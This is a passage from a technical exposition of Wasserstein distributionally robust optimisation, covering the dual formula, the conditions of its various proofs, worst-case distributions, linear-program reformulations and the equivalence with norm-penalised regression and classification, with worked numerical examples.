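|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 and 4.50 | 1.25 | 8.25 |
| 5.47 | 1.22 and 3.67 | 0.25 | 7.49 |
| 10 | 1.11 and 3.33 | 0.06 | 8.06 |

At λ = 3, the penalty on movement is too low and the samples use five times the budget, while at λ = 10 it is too high and most of the budget is left over. This suggests computing the worst case by raising λ when the moves use more than ε^p and lowering it when they use less. The expression to be minimised is convex in λ, so the method does not get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a given λ, the N searches are independent and can run in parallel.

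The sample at 3 moves further because x² is steeper there. Moving both samples by 0.5 would also use the whole budget, but the average loss would be only 7.25. Using the whole budget to move only the sample at 3 would give about 7.37.

The triangle inequality confirms the result without duality. The squared W_2 distance from a distribution to the point mass at 0 is the distribution's mean squared value, so the data are at distance √5 from that point mass. Any distribution within 0.5 of the data is at most √5 + 0.5 from it, so its mean squared value is at most (√5 + 0.5)².

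Blanchet and Murthy show that if the best λ is positive and a worst-case plan exists, the plan uses the whole budget. The exception is λ = 0, which occurs when the budget is large enough to move all the probability to the highest loss. Suppose the shop with recorded delays of 0, 0, 1 and 3 days knows that no delivery can be more than 3 days late. Moving every record to 3 days takes an average distance of 2. With order 1 and ε = 2.5, this leaves 0.5 of the budget unused. A larger radius would not change the worst case, and the method is then equivalent to classical robust optimisation.

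### What each proof assumed

The formula looks the same in all five papers, but they prove it under different conditions:

| Proof | Possible samples | Loss | Ground cost | Nominal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Closed convex subset of d-dimensional space | Maximum of finitely many concave functions | A norm, order 1 | N samples |
| Zhao and Guan | Closed, bounded and convex set | Continuous and bounded | A continuous distance, order 1 | N samples |
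| Blanchet and Murthy | Any Polish space | Upper semicontinuous, with a finite nominal average | Lower semicontinuous, zero only for staying put | Any |
| Gao and Kleywegt | Any Polish space | Upper semicontinuous, with a finite nominal average | A distance to the power p ≥ 1 | Any with a finite p-th moment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any measurable space | Any measurable loss whose nominal average is not −∞ | Any nonnegative measurable cost, zero for staying put | Any, under a condition on exchanging two operations |

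A Polish space has a distance under which no limit points are missing and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Ordinary d-dimensional space and the space of continuous paths over a time interval are both Polish. An upper semicontinuous function takes the higher value wherever it jumps. A charge of 1 for every delivery at least 3 days late is upper semicontinuous, because it already applies at exactly 3 days.

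For a decision based on a table of numerical records, the conditions in the first two rows are often enough. Blanchet and Murthy needed more because their samples were whole paths. In one of their examples, an insurer with detailed claims records wants the probability of ruin, which is the probability that its reserves fall below zero at some time. This depends on the entire path of the reserves. Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement, makes the calculation easy but is only an approximation. Relative entropy cannot measure the error, because no ratio of probabilities is defined between Brownian motion and a process that moves in straight segments. Transport cost can, because it compares one path with another. The dual formula takes an expectation only under the nominal distribution, so the insurer can draw Brownian paths without simulating any of the alternatives.

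Blanchet and Murthy suspected that Gao and Kleywegt tacitly assume in their proof that every closed ball of samples is compact, which is false for spaces of paths. Gao and Kleywegt state their duality theorem for all Polish spaces, and add a compactness condition only when they ask whether a worst-case distribution exists. They also need general spaces, to handle recorded sequences of arrival times.

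Their proof constructs distributions, while the other proofs show that the duality gap must be zero. It uses the points found by the searches when λ is slightly above its best value, where the transport cost is at most the budget, and when λ is slightly below it, where the cost is at least the budget. Mixing the two sets of points gives a distribution whose transport cost almost exactly equals the budget and whose expected loss is as close as desired to the dual value.

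### The short proof

Zhang and colleagues study how the worst case changes with the budget. Let V(r) be the highest expected loss when the transport cost is at most r. The worst case in the ball of radius ε is then V(ε^p).

V is concave. Suppose one distribution has transport cost at most r_1 and another has transport cost at most r_2. An equal mixture of the two has transport cost at most (r_1 + r_2)/2, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. Taking the worst case over both distributions shows that V at the midpoint is at least the average of V(r_1) and V(r_2), as concavity requires.

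A finite concave function is fully described, for positive budgets, by the straight lines that touch it from above. The touching line with slope λ meets the vertical axis at height

H(λ) = sup over r of [ V(r) − λr ]

and V(r) is the lowest of all these lines at r:

V(r) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + H(λ) }

The heights H are the Legendre transform of V, up to signs, and applying the transform twice returns V. H(λ) is the highest value of expected loss minus λ times transport cost, with no limit on the budget. A plan determines both the expected loss and the transport cost, so H(λ) is also the maximum expected value of ℓ(x') − λ c(x, x') over all plans that start from P.

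The last step replaces this best plan with the best destination for each starting point. For N samples this is obvious, because a plan can send each sample to any point. A continuous nominal distribution has infinitely many starting points, and the chosen destinations must form a function with a well-defined average. Zhang and colleagues call this exchange of maximum and average the interchangeability principle. They prove that the formula holds for every positive radius exactly when the principle holds for every positive λ, and they regard the principle as weaker than the assumptions in all earlier proofs. The rest of their argument uses only functions of one variable.

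For the data 1 and 3, the worst case at budget r is V(r) = (√5 + √r)². Its slope is λ, the rate at which the worst case rises as the budget grows. The slope is 1 + √5/√r, which is 5.47 at r = 0.25. Increasing the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 therefore raises the worst case by about 0.054, close to 5.47 × 0.01. The worst case is concave in the budget ε^p but not necessarily in the radius ε. In this example it is (√5 + ε)² as a function of ε, which curves upwards.

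Zhang and colleagues exclude a radius of exactly zero because the dual formula can fail there. Suppose every sample is 0, and the loss is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. At radius zero the expected loss is 0. At any positive radius, the worst-case distribution moves every sample slightly away from 0, so the expected loss is 1. The dual formula gives 1 in both cases, which is wrong at radius zero. The loss in this example is not upper semicontinuous, because it takes the lower value at its jump. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a similar loss to show that, without upper semicontinuity, the robust value may fail to approach the true optimum even as the radius shrinks with more data.

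### Losses that grow faster than the cost

In the worked example, order 2 was essential. Under order 1 with the same radius, nature can take a small amount m of probability from the sample at 3 and move it up by r, as long as m · r is at most 0.5. The expected loss then rises by

m[(3 + r)² − 9] = m(6r + r²) = 3 + 0.5r

when m · r = 0.5. This has no upper limit, so nature can make the expected loss as large as it likes by moving ever less probability ever further. A smaller radius does not help. Because V is concave, it is either finite for every budget or infinite for every positive one.

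The dual formula gives the same answer. Since x'² eventually outgrows λ|x' − x| for any λ, every search is infinite and no price is high enough to stop the movement. Gao and Kleywegt define a growth rate

κ = limsup of [ ℓ(x') − ℓ(x_0) ] / ‖x' − x_0‖^p as x' moves infinitely far from a fixed point x_0

where limsup is the largest value that the ratio keeps approaching. Any λ below κ makes the search infinite, and if κ itself is infinite, so is the worst case. For x² under order 2, κ = 1, which is why the search in the worked example needed λ > 1. Under order 1 it is infinite. For the upper semicontinuous losses that Gao and Kleywegt treat, a finite κ ensures a finite worst case.

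The order p must therefore be at least 2 for a loss that grows quadratically with distance, while any p ≥ 1 is allowed for a loss that grows linearly. Blanchet and Murthy similarly conclude that for general ground costs, which need not be powers of a distance, the cost of moving far away must grow at least as fast as the loss there.

If the possible samples form a bounded set, the worst case of an upper semicontinuous loss is always finite. But a bound on the samples may only hide the problem. With the data 1 and 3, order 1 and ε = 0.5, suppose the quantity cannot exceed a known limit. Nature's best move takes a little probability from 3 to that limit, and the worst expected loss is

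5 + 0.5 × (3 + limit)

This is 11.5 for a limit of 10, 56.5 for a limit of 100 and 506.5 for a limit of 1,000. The figure depends mainly on an upper limit that the modeller may have chosen casually, as the spike under Burg entropy did in the newsvendor comparison. Under order 2 the answer stays at 7.49 for all three limits, because the worst-case points, 1.22 and 3.67, are well below them.

### When no distribution is the worst

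The worst-case expected loss can be finite even when no distribution attains it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with one sample at 0, order 1 and the loss max(0, x − 1). Let the radius ε be 0.5. Moving a probability of 0.1 to 5 gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and moving 0.01 to 50 gives 0.01 × 49 = 0.49. The expected loss approaches 0.5 as a smaller probability moves farther, with the destination tending to infinity. It never reaches 0.5 because moving from 0 to 1 uses some of the allowed distance without adding any loss.

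The dual formula still gives the correct value of 0.5, which is enough for a decision-maker who needs only a guarantee. Someone who wants to inspect the worst case as a stress test has to accept a distribution that only comes close to that value. The difficulty arises because the best λ equals the growth rate κ, which is 1. Gao and Kleywegt show that in ordinary d-dimensional space a worst-case distribution always exists when the best λ is above κ, and they give exact conditions for when the two are equal. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that one exists for their class of losses if the set of possible samples is closed and bounded, or if the whole loss is concave.

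### Why N + 1 points are enough

When a worst-case distribution exists, it places each sample's probability on points that maximise that sample's search at the best λ. If each search has only one maximiser, all of a sample's probability moves to a single point, so the worst case has at most N distinct points, as in the example with 1 and 3.

When a search has several maximisers, they tie on loss minus λ times cost, but one may be near the sample with a moderate loss and another far away with a high one. If sending every tied sample to its nearer point uses less than the transport budget, and sending every one to its further point exceeds it, the worst-case distribution has to put some of the tied weight on the nearer points and the rest on the further ones.

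Gao and Kleywegt first show that two destinations per sample are sufficient, which gives up to 2N points. Choosing what fraction of each sample goes to the nearer destination is then a linear program with N fractions, each between 0 and 1, and one budget constraint. Such a program always has a solution at a corner of its feasible set, where N of the constraints hold with equality. The budget constraint is only one of these, so at least N − 1 of the fractions are exactly 0 or 1. At most one sample therefore splits in two, and the total is at most N + 1 points.

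The delivery records show such a split. Suppose the shop pays a penalty of 1 whenever a delivery is at least 3 days late, so that the expected loss is the probability of this event. In the records 0, 0, 1 and 3 it is 1/4. Let the order be 1 and ε = 0.75. Nature starts with the cheapest move, which takes the 1-day record to 3 days and costs 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The remaining 0.25 is not enough to move an on-time record by 3 days, since that would cost 0.75, but it is enough for a third of one. The worst-case probability is

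1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 = 7/12, or about 0.583

The dual formula gives the same result. At λ = 1/3, the search gives 1 for the record at 3 days, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the record at 1 day, and 0 for each on-time record. The average is 1/3, and adding λε = 0.25 gives 0.583. The on-time records are the tied ones, because moving one to 3 days adds a penalty of 1 but subtracts 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the value is 0 whether or not it moves.

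The bound of N + 1 points cannot be improved in general. With a single record at 0 and the same penalty and radius, the worst case leaves three quarters of the probability at 0 and moves a quarter to 3, so it has two points when N = 1.

The rule in the shop example is a threshold. It moves whatever lies within a transport cost of 1/λ of the bad event and leaves the rest. Blanchet and Murthy prove a version for nominal distributions without ties, in which the worst-case probability of an event equals the nominal probability of an enlarged event. The enlarged event includes every sample within a transport cost of 1/λ of the original event. For the insurer, the worst-case chance of ruin is the chance that a Brownian path comes close enough to ruin, so the insurer needs no new model of the reserves.

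If the loss is concave and the ground cost is convex, even the one split is unnecessary. Replacing two destinations by their weighted average does not lower the expected loss or raise the cost, so each sample needs only one destination and the problem becomes

max over x'_1, …, x'_N of (1/N) Σ ℓ(x'_i), subject to (1/N) Σ ‖x'_i − x_i‖^p ≤ ε^p

This is classical robust optimisation over the positions of the N samples. For losses that are not concave, Gao and Kleywegt approximate the worst case by cutting each sample into M pieces of equal weight and letting each piece move separately. When the best λ is above κ and the loss grows at most linearly with distance, the error is at most a constant divided by NM. In the shop's case, M = 3 is exact because the split uses thirds.

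### Losses made of concave pieces

The formula is only useful for computation if the searches are manageable. For a fixed λ, the term −λ‖x' − x_i‖^p is concave in x'. If ℓ is concave too, the search has no false peaks, and standard methods find its maximum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn extend this to any loss of the form

ℓ(x) = max of ℓ_1(x), …, ℓ_K(x)

where every ℓ_k is concave. Such a loss need not be concave itself. A V-shaped loss, for instance, is the maximum of two straight lines. But the order of two maximisations does not matter, so one can search with each piece separately and keep the best result. N searches with many possible peaks become NK searches with one peak each.

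Take a newsvendor who pays 1 for each unsold paper and 99 for each missed sale, stocks 62 papers, and knows that demand is between 0 and 100. The loss at demand x is the larger of 62 − x and 99(x − 62), so K = 2. Suppose there is just one record, a demand of 50, and the order is 1. For λ between 1 and 99, the unsold-paper piece is highest if demand stays at 50, where it gives 12. The missed-sale piece is highest at a demand of 100, where it gives 99 × 38 − 50λ = 3,762 − 50λ. The two tie at λ = 75. With ε = 1, the worst case leaves 98% of the probability at 50 and moves 2% to 100, and its expected loss is

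0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × 3,762 = 87

which equals λε + 12, as duality requires. Order 1 does not prevent a spike at the upper limit of demand here, because the loss from missed sales rises by more than λ for every unit moved.

The calculation above found λ by hand. To let a solver find it, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn introduce a number s_i for each sample and minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i, while requiring that

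sup over x' of [ ℓ_k(x') − λ ‖x' − x_i‖ ] ≤ s_i for every sample i and piece k

Each of these NK conditions still contains a search over infinitely many points. The dual norm removes it. By definition, λ‖v‖ is the largest value of z · v over all vectors z with ‖z‖∗ ≤ λ. A theorem on exchanging minimum and maximum then turns each condition into the existence of one vector z_ik with ‖z_ik‖∗ ≤ λ and

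sup over x' of [ ℓ_k(x') − z_ik · (x' − x_i) ] ≤ s_i

The norm is now a linear term, and the remaining supremum is the conjugate of −ℓ_k, up to a change of sign and a term that depends only on x_i. Many common functions have conjugates with explicit formulas. The result is a convex program with finitely many variables.

If the pieces are not concave, this exchange may not be exact, but the program still gives an upper bound on the worst case. That bound is safe, though it may be too cautious.

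### The linear program and its size

The simplest case has linear pieces ℓ_k(x) = a_k · x + b_k and possible samples that satisfy J linear inequalities, written Cx ≤ h. The program is then to minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i subject to, for every i and k,

b_k + a_k · x_i + γ_ik · (h − Cx_i) ≤ s_i

‖Cᵀγ_ik − a_k‖∗ ≤ λ

γ_ik ≥ 0

Each γ_ik is a vector of J multipliers, one for each limit on the samples. In the newsvendor example, the missed-sale piece has a slope of 99, which exceeds λ = 75 by 24, so its multiplier for the limit of 100 is 24. The piece's value at the record is 99 × (50 − 62) = −1,188. The limit is 50 above the record, so the multiplier adds 24 × 50 = 1,200. The total is 12, which matches the direct search. If there are no limits on the samples, the multipliers disappear and the program reduces to the average loss plus a penalty.

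The problem has 1 + N + NKJ variables, NK inequalities for the values and NK conditions on the norm, plus the requirement that the multipliers be nonnegative. If the ground cost uses the ℓ1 norm, the dual norm is ℓ∞, and each norm condition becomes 2d linear inequalities. If it uses ℓ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1, and each condition becomes a set of linear inequalities after adding d variables. Either way, the problem is a linear program. With the Euclidean norm, it is still convex but generally not linear.

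The newsvendor problem with 50 records has K = 2, J = 2 and d = 1, so its program has 251 variables, 100 inequalities for the values and 200 for the norm. With 500 records, it has 2,501 variables. The radius appears only as a coefficient in the objective, so increasing it does not make the program bigger.

Choosing the best stock at the same time adds only one variable, because the slopes −1 and 99 do not depend on the stock and the intercepts depend on it linearly. More generally, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain a single convex program that finds the model and the worst case together if a_k and b_k are linear in the model's parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex. For some other losses, the method computes the worst case efficiently for a fixed model but does not efficiently choose the model. One example is the probability that a system leaves a safe region bounded by flat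 faces. The framework applies because the loss, 1 outside the region and 0 inside, is a maximum of concave pieces. But if the designer can also move the faces, the joint problem becomes non-convex.

The worst-case distribution comes from a companion program. For each sample and piece, it chooses a weight α_ik and a quantity q_ik, which equals the weight times the displacement, and maximises

(1/N) Σ Σ α_ik ℓ_k(x_i + q_ik/α_ik)

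subject to (1/N) Σ Σ ‖q_ik‖ ≤ ε and weights that add up to 1 for each sample, with every destination inside the set of possible samples. In the newsvendor example, the piece for missed sales has α = 0.02 and a displacement of 50, so q = 1. Using this product as a variable keeps the problem convex, because each term of the sum is concave in α_ik and q_ik jointly. The solution may have up to NK points, although a worst-case distribution with at most N + 1 points also exists whenever there is one at all.

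The size of the program is a problem only when K is large. In two-stage planning, a firm makes a decision now and responds at the lowest cost once the uncertain quantity is known, so its loss is the optimal value of another linear program. If only the prices in that program are uncertain, the loss is concave and K = 1. If the demands are uncertain instead, K is the number of corners of a polytope, which can grow exponentially with the number of its faces. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and more than a million corners.

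If the loss and the ground cost are both sums over days, the search for the worst sample splits into a separate search for each day. Suppose each sample is a record of demand over 30 days, and the newsvendor's loss is the sum of 30 daily losses with two pieces each. Written as a single maximum, the total loss has 2^30 pieces, more than a billion. Splitting the search by day instead gives 50 × 2 × 30 = 3,000 searches for 50 records, each with one peak. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the resulting program is exact, and its size grows in proportion to NKT, where T is the number of days.

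## When the worst case equals a norm penalty

If nothing limits where samples can move, the linear program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduces to the average loss plus a penalty. For several standard models, statisticians had already used this penalty for years, often as a multiple of the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the weights. Before anyone applied Wasserstein balls to these models, researchers in robust optimisation had also found the link between worst cases and penalties by perturbing data matrices.

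### Disturbing a table of data

In linear regression, the data form a table X with one row x_i per sample and one column per feature. A model with weights w predicts each output y_i as w · x_i, and its errors form the residual vector y − Xw. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret with the first result of this kind. El Ghaoui and Lebret limited the sum of the squared changes to the table's entries. Minimising the longest residual vector such changes can produce is equivalent to penalising the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

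Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited each column separately. If column j can change by any vector of length at most c_j, then

greatest length of the residual vector = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ c_j |w_j|

With equal limits, the penalty is a multiple of the ℓ1 norm, as in the lasso. Robert Tibshirani introduced this regression method in 1996, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The usual lasso squares the length of the residual vector, but adjusting the penalty's coefficient gives the same solutions.

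Changing column j by δ_j changes the residual vector by −w_j δ_j, which has length at most c_j |w_j|, so by the triangle inequality the new residual vector's length is at most the right-hand side. It reaches this bound when each −w_j δ_j has its maximum length and points along the original residual vector. Suppose two samples have residuals 0.6 and 0.8, so the residual vector has length 1, and let w = (2, −1) with a limit of 0.1 on each column. The worst case changes the first column by −0.1 · (0.6, 0.8) and the second by 0.1 · (0.6, 0.8). The residuals become 0.78 and 1.04, and the length becomes 1.3, which is 1 + 0.1 · 3.

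The worst case also explains why some weights are zero. A feature gets no weight if a disturbance within the limit could remove its remaining correlation with the residuals. Xu and colleagues also showed that if a norm limits the sizes of the column changes jointly, the penalty is the dual norm of the weights. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the lasso result as a standard theorem.

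In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor turned to classification with labels y of +1 or −1. Call y(w · x) the margin of a sample, which is positive when the classifier is right. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Earlier robust classifiers let every sample move by the full allowed distance at once. Xu and colleagues limited the total distance over all N samples to Nε instead, and found that

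worst average hinge loss = average hinge loss + ε‖w‖∗

provided that no linear classifier labels every sample correctly. Under this condition, every choice of w misclassifies some sample, and nature can spend the whole budget pushing that sample further to the wrong side, where each unit of distance raises its loss by ‖w‖∗. If all the margins are well above 1, a small push adds nothing to the hinge loss, and the penalty is only an upper bound.

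### Order 1 and a linear score

A Wasserstein ball removes the condition on the data, because a distribution in the ball can move a small part of a sample's probability mass very far. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, proved the first such result for logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a label from the score w · x, and its loss at margin t is log(1 + e^(−t)). When the Wasserstein distance has order 1, the labels are fixed and the inputs are unrestricted, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss plus ε‖w‖∗.

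The same argument works for any convex loss f of the margin with Lipschitz constant L:

max over the ball of E_Q[f(y(w · x))] = (1/N) Σ f(y_i(w · x_i)) + ε L ‖w‖∗

The right-hand side is the Lipschitz bound from the background section, with L‖w‖∗ as the constant.

To show that nature can get arbitrarily close to the bound, take a vector v of norm 1 with w · v = ‖w‖∗. Moving an input by r along v or −v shifts its margin by exactly r‖w‖∗ in either direction. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so its steepness approaches L at one end of the line or the other. Let nature move a fraction ε/r of each sample a distance r towards that end. The transport cost is (ε/r) · r = ε, and the expected loss rises by

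(1/N) Σ (ε/r) [ f(t_i ± r‖w‖∗) − f(t_i) ]

where t_i is the margin of sample i and the sign is the one that leads to the steep end. As r grows, each bracket divided by r approaches L‖w‖∗, so the total rise approaches ε L ‖w‖∗.

The dual formula gives the same result. If λ is below L‖w‖∗, the supremum for each sample is infinite. If λ is at least L‖w‖∗, moving a sample never raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so the supremum is the loss at the original sample. The best λ is therefore L‖w‖∗, and the term λε becomes the penalty εL‖w‖∗.

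For the logistic loss, L = 1. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the penalty depends on how the ground cost measures the movement of inputs:

| Norm for moving inputs | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.4 |

### A worst case that runs off to infinity

As with the earlier loss max(0, x − 1), the formula can be exact even though no distribution in the ball attains its value. Take a single sample with margin 0, so that its logistic loss is log 2, about 0.693, and move inputs in the ℓ2 norm. With the same weights and radius, the formula gives 1.193. Each of these moves uses the whole budget:

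| Share of probability moved | Distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.974 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1.186 |
| 1/1,000 | 100 | 1.192 |

The slope of the logistic loss is always less than 1 in absolute value, so moving less probability a greater distance brings the expected loss closer to 1.193 but never reaches it. The penalty of 0.5 is therefore exact only if inputs can lie arbitrarily far away. With the hinge loss and a misclassified sample, the slope is already at its steepest, so small moves are enough to reach the bound.

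Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that, under certain conditions on the data, moving whole samples gives the same problem as moving probability. Without those conditions, they know of no efficient algorithm for the whole-sample version, while the probability version can be solved efficiently for any dataset.

### What a price on labels adds

The norm penalty assumes that changing a label has infinite cost. The 2015 paper also covers a finite cost κ. Switching the label of a sample with margin t changes its logistic loss from log(1 + e^(−t)) to log(1 + e^t), an increase of exactly t. For fixed weights, the worst expected loss becomes

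min over λ ≥ ‖w‖∗ of { λε + average loss + (1/N) Σ max(0, t_i − λκ) }

The extra sum includes only samples that the model classifies correctly with a large margin, because a wrong label would increase the loss most for these samples, so the sum discourages extreme confidence.

Suppose w = (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm and ε = 0.1 are as before, κ = 1, and one of 20 samples has margin 9 while the rest have margins below 5. Moving inputs raises the expected loss by at most 5 per unit of budget, while switching the label of the sample with margin 9 raises it by 9 per unit. The switch uses 0.05 of the budget and adds 0.45 to the expected loss. Using the remaining 0.05 to move inputs adds at most 0.25, so the total penalty is 0.7 instead of 0.5. If ten samples had margin 9, the worst case would use the whole budget to switch labels, and the penalty would be 0.9. With κ = 2, a switch adds only 4.5 per unit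 of budget, so the penalty returns to 0.5.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as the modeller's trust in the labels. They argue that an infinite κ assumes that the input determines the label and that every label was recorded correctly, which they consider untenable in most applications. Their claim about the input seems too strong, because even with κ = ∞, a scan labelled "ill" can be moved onto one labelled "healthy", and the resulting distribution gives the same input both labels. An infinite κ does, however, rule out wrongly recorded labels. Using a finite κ made the problem slower to solve but still practical. With 1,000 samples, their solver took 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 for logistic regression with a norm penalty and 2.1 without the penalty.

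### Order 2 and the square-root lasso

Under order 1, the worst expected squared error is infinite for any nonzero w, so least squares needs order 2. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy with the exact result for fixed outputs:

max over the ball of E_Q[(y − w · x)²] = (RMSE + ε‖w‖∗)²

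where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the data.

For the upper bound, let e_i = y_i − w · x_i be the residual of sample i. Moving the input by a distance r_i changes the residual by at most ‖w‖∗ r_i. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, a version of the triangle inequality called Minkowski's inequality. The new root mean squared error is therefore at most

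RMSE + ‖w‖∗ · √(mean of r_i²) ≤ RMSE + ε‖w‖∗

The same holds when nature splits samples, with the mean taken over all the pieces.

Minkowski's inequality is an equality when the two lists of numbers are proportional. The worst case is therefore reached by moving each sample a distance proportional to its existing error, r_i = ε|e_i| / RMSE, in the direction that increases the error fastest. The mean of r_i² is then ε², and every residual grows by the same factor, 1 + ε‖w‖∗ / RMSE. If the model fits perfectly, so that RMSE is zero, moving every sample by ε reaches the worst case.

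For residuals of 1 and 7, the mean squared error is 25 and the RMSE is 5. With w = (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (5 + 0.5)² = 30.25. In the worst case, the inputs move by 0.02 and 0.14, which changes the residuals to 1.1 and 7.7. Their squares, 1.21 and 59.29, average 30.25. Unlike the logistic worst case, this one involves only short moves, and a distribution in the ball attains it. The earlier example with data 1 and 3 and loss x² is the special case in which ‖w‖∗ = 1.

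Minimising the square of RMSE + ε‖w‖∗ gives the same weights as minimising the sum itself. If changes to the inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty uses the ℓ1 norm and the method is the square-root lasso, which Alexandre Belloni and colleagues proposed in 2011 for other reasons. One advantage of taking the root is that a suitable penalty coefficient no longer depends on the noise level. If the outputs are in grams instead of kilograms, the RMSE and the weights both grow a thousandfold, so the same ε selects the same model. In the ordinary lasso, the squared error grows a millionfold and the penalty only a thousandfold, so the coefficient has to change to select the same model.

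Xu and colleagues' column disturbances lead to the same objective. Dividing their formula by √N and setting each limit c_j to ε√N gives RMSE + ε‖w‖₁. The worst disturbance is also the same, because changing each column along the residual vector moves each sample in proportion to its error. The Wasserstein ball contains many distributions that column disturbances cannot produce, but for the lasso none of them is worse.

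*On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) shows that if the outputs can move as well, the penalty applies to the longer vector (1, −w). The ℓ1 norm increases by 1 for every w, so the chosen model stays the same. For w = (3, 4), it goes from 7 to 8, while the ℓ2 norm goes from 5 to √26, about 5.1. The ℓ∞ norm becomes the larger of 1 and the largest absolute weight, so weights below 1 in absolute value no longer affect the penalty.

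### Which losses allow an exact penalty

Wu and colleagues explain why the dual norm keeps appearing. As the distribution of x ranges over a ball of radius ε, with labels fixed, the distribution of the margin y(w · x) ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖w‖∗ around its nominal distribution. This holds for Wasserstein distances of every order, so w affects the worst case only through the nominal margins and ‖w‖∗. The remaining question is which loss functions of one variable make a larger radius simply add a penalty.

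For orders above 1, there are very few. Let f be a convex loss of one variable, let p be above 1 (possibly infinite), and suppose that f has a finite expected value for every random variable with a finite p-th moment, or every bounded one if p = ∞. Wu and colleagues prove that

min over w in D of max over the ball of E_Q[f(w · x)] = min over w in D of { E_P[f(w · x)] + Cε‖w‖∗ }

holds for some C > 0, and for every nominal distribution P with a finite p-th moment, every ε ≥ 0 and every set D of allowed weights, if and only if f has one of two forms:

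- a straight line, f(t) = Ct + b or −Ct + b
- an absolute value, f(t) = C|t − m| + b

Here x already includes the sign of the label in classification, and the output in regression.

The logistic loss shows why the order-2 worst case does not always equal a norm penalty. With a single sample, w = (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm and ε = 0.1, the order-1 worst case adds 0.5 to the loss whatever the sample's margin. The order-2 worst case adds about 0.50 if the margin is −10, 0.28 if it is 0, and 0.006 if it is 10. A sample that is confidently and correctly classified has to move a long way before its loss increases noticeably, and order 2 restricts long moves more than order 1 does. No penalty on the weights alone can match all three figures. The absolute error avoids this problem because it rises at the same constant rate on both sides of its minimum.

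Losses raised to the power p can have a penalty of another form, as the squared error does. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, Wu and colleagues show that

max over the ball of E_Q[f(w · x)^p] = ( E_P[f(w · x)^p]^(1/p) + ε‖w‖∗ )^p

for four kinds of function:

- f(t) = max(0, t − m)
- f(t) = max(0, m − t)
- f(t) = max(0, |t − m₁| − m₂), with m₂ ≥ 0
- f(t) = |t − m| + b, with b > 0

The squared error is the third kind with p = 2 and m₁ = m₂ = 0, and the squared hinge loss is the second with m = 1. A companion theorem, which Wu and colleagues call an "impossibility" theorem, gives a converse. Suppose f is nonnegative, convex and Lipschitz, and p is an integer above 1. If the formula, with Cε in place of ε, holds after minimising over w for every nominal distribution with a finite p-th moment, every radius and every set of weights, then f is C times one of these four functions.

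For the usual losses, the position is:

| Loss | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Average + penalty | Average + the same penalty |
| Logistic | Average + penalty | No exact penalty on the weights alone |
| Hinge | Average + penalty | No exact penalty on the weights alone |
| Squared error | Infinite | (Root of average + penalty)² |
| Squared hinge | Infinite | (Root of average + penalty)² |

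The exponential loss e^(−t), which the classification method AdaBoost uses, grows so fast that its worst case is infinite under any finite order. Under order ∞, the worst case lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗, which multiplies the average loss by e^(ε‖w‖∗). For w = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and the Euclidean norm, that factor is about 1.65.

Exact penalties also exist for some criteria other than the average. One version of the support vector machine minimises the conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean loss over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. With the order-1 Wasserstein distance and a 5% share, the penalty is ε‖w‖∗ divided by 0.05, or twenty times as large, because only the 5% of probability that enters the mean has to move.

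### When one dataset and one radius are enough

The impossibility theorems require a formula to work for every nominal distribution and every radius. A modeller has one dataset and usually one radius in mind, so weaker conditions may do. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give such conditions for a fixed model. For order 1, there must be a constant L such that:

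- from any sample x_i to any possible point x', the loss changes by at most L times the distance
- for each sample and any small tolerance τ, there is a point at a finite distance of at least ε to which the loss rises by at least L − τ per unit of distance

The worst expected loss is then the average loss plus Lε. The first condition is weaker than the usual Lipschitz condition because one of the two points is always a sample. The second ensures that a fraction of each sample's probability mass can be moved to a point where the loss has risen by close to L per unit of distance. The result does not require the loss to be convex or the distance to be a norm.

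For p > 1, the loss must be g^p, where g is nonnegative and satisfies the first condition. The steep rise in g must occur at a distance of exactly ε g(x_i) / (average loss)^(1/p), which is the same proportional move as in the least-squares derivation. If the average loss is zero, any distance of at least ε suffices.

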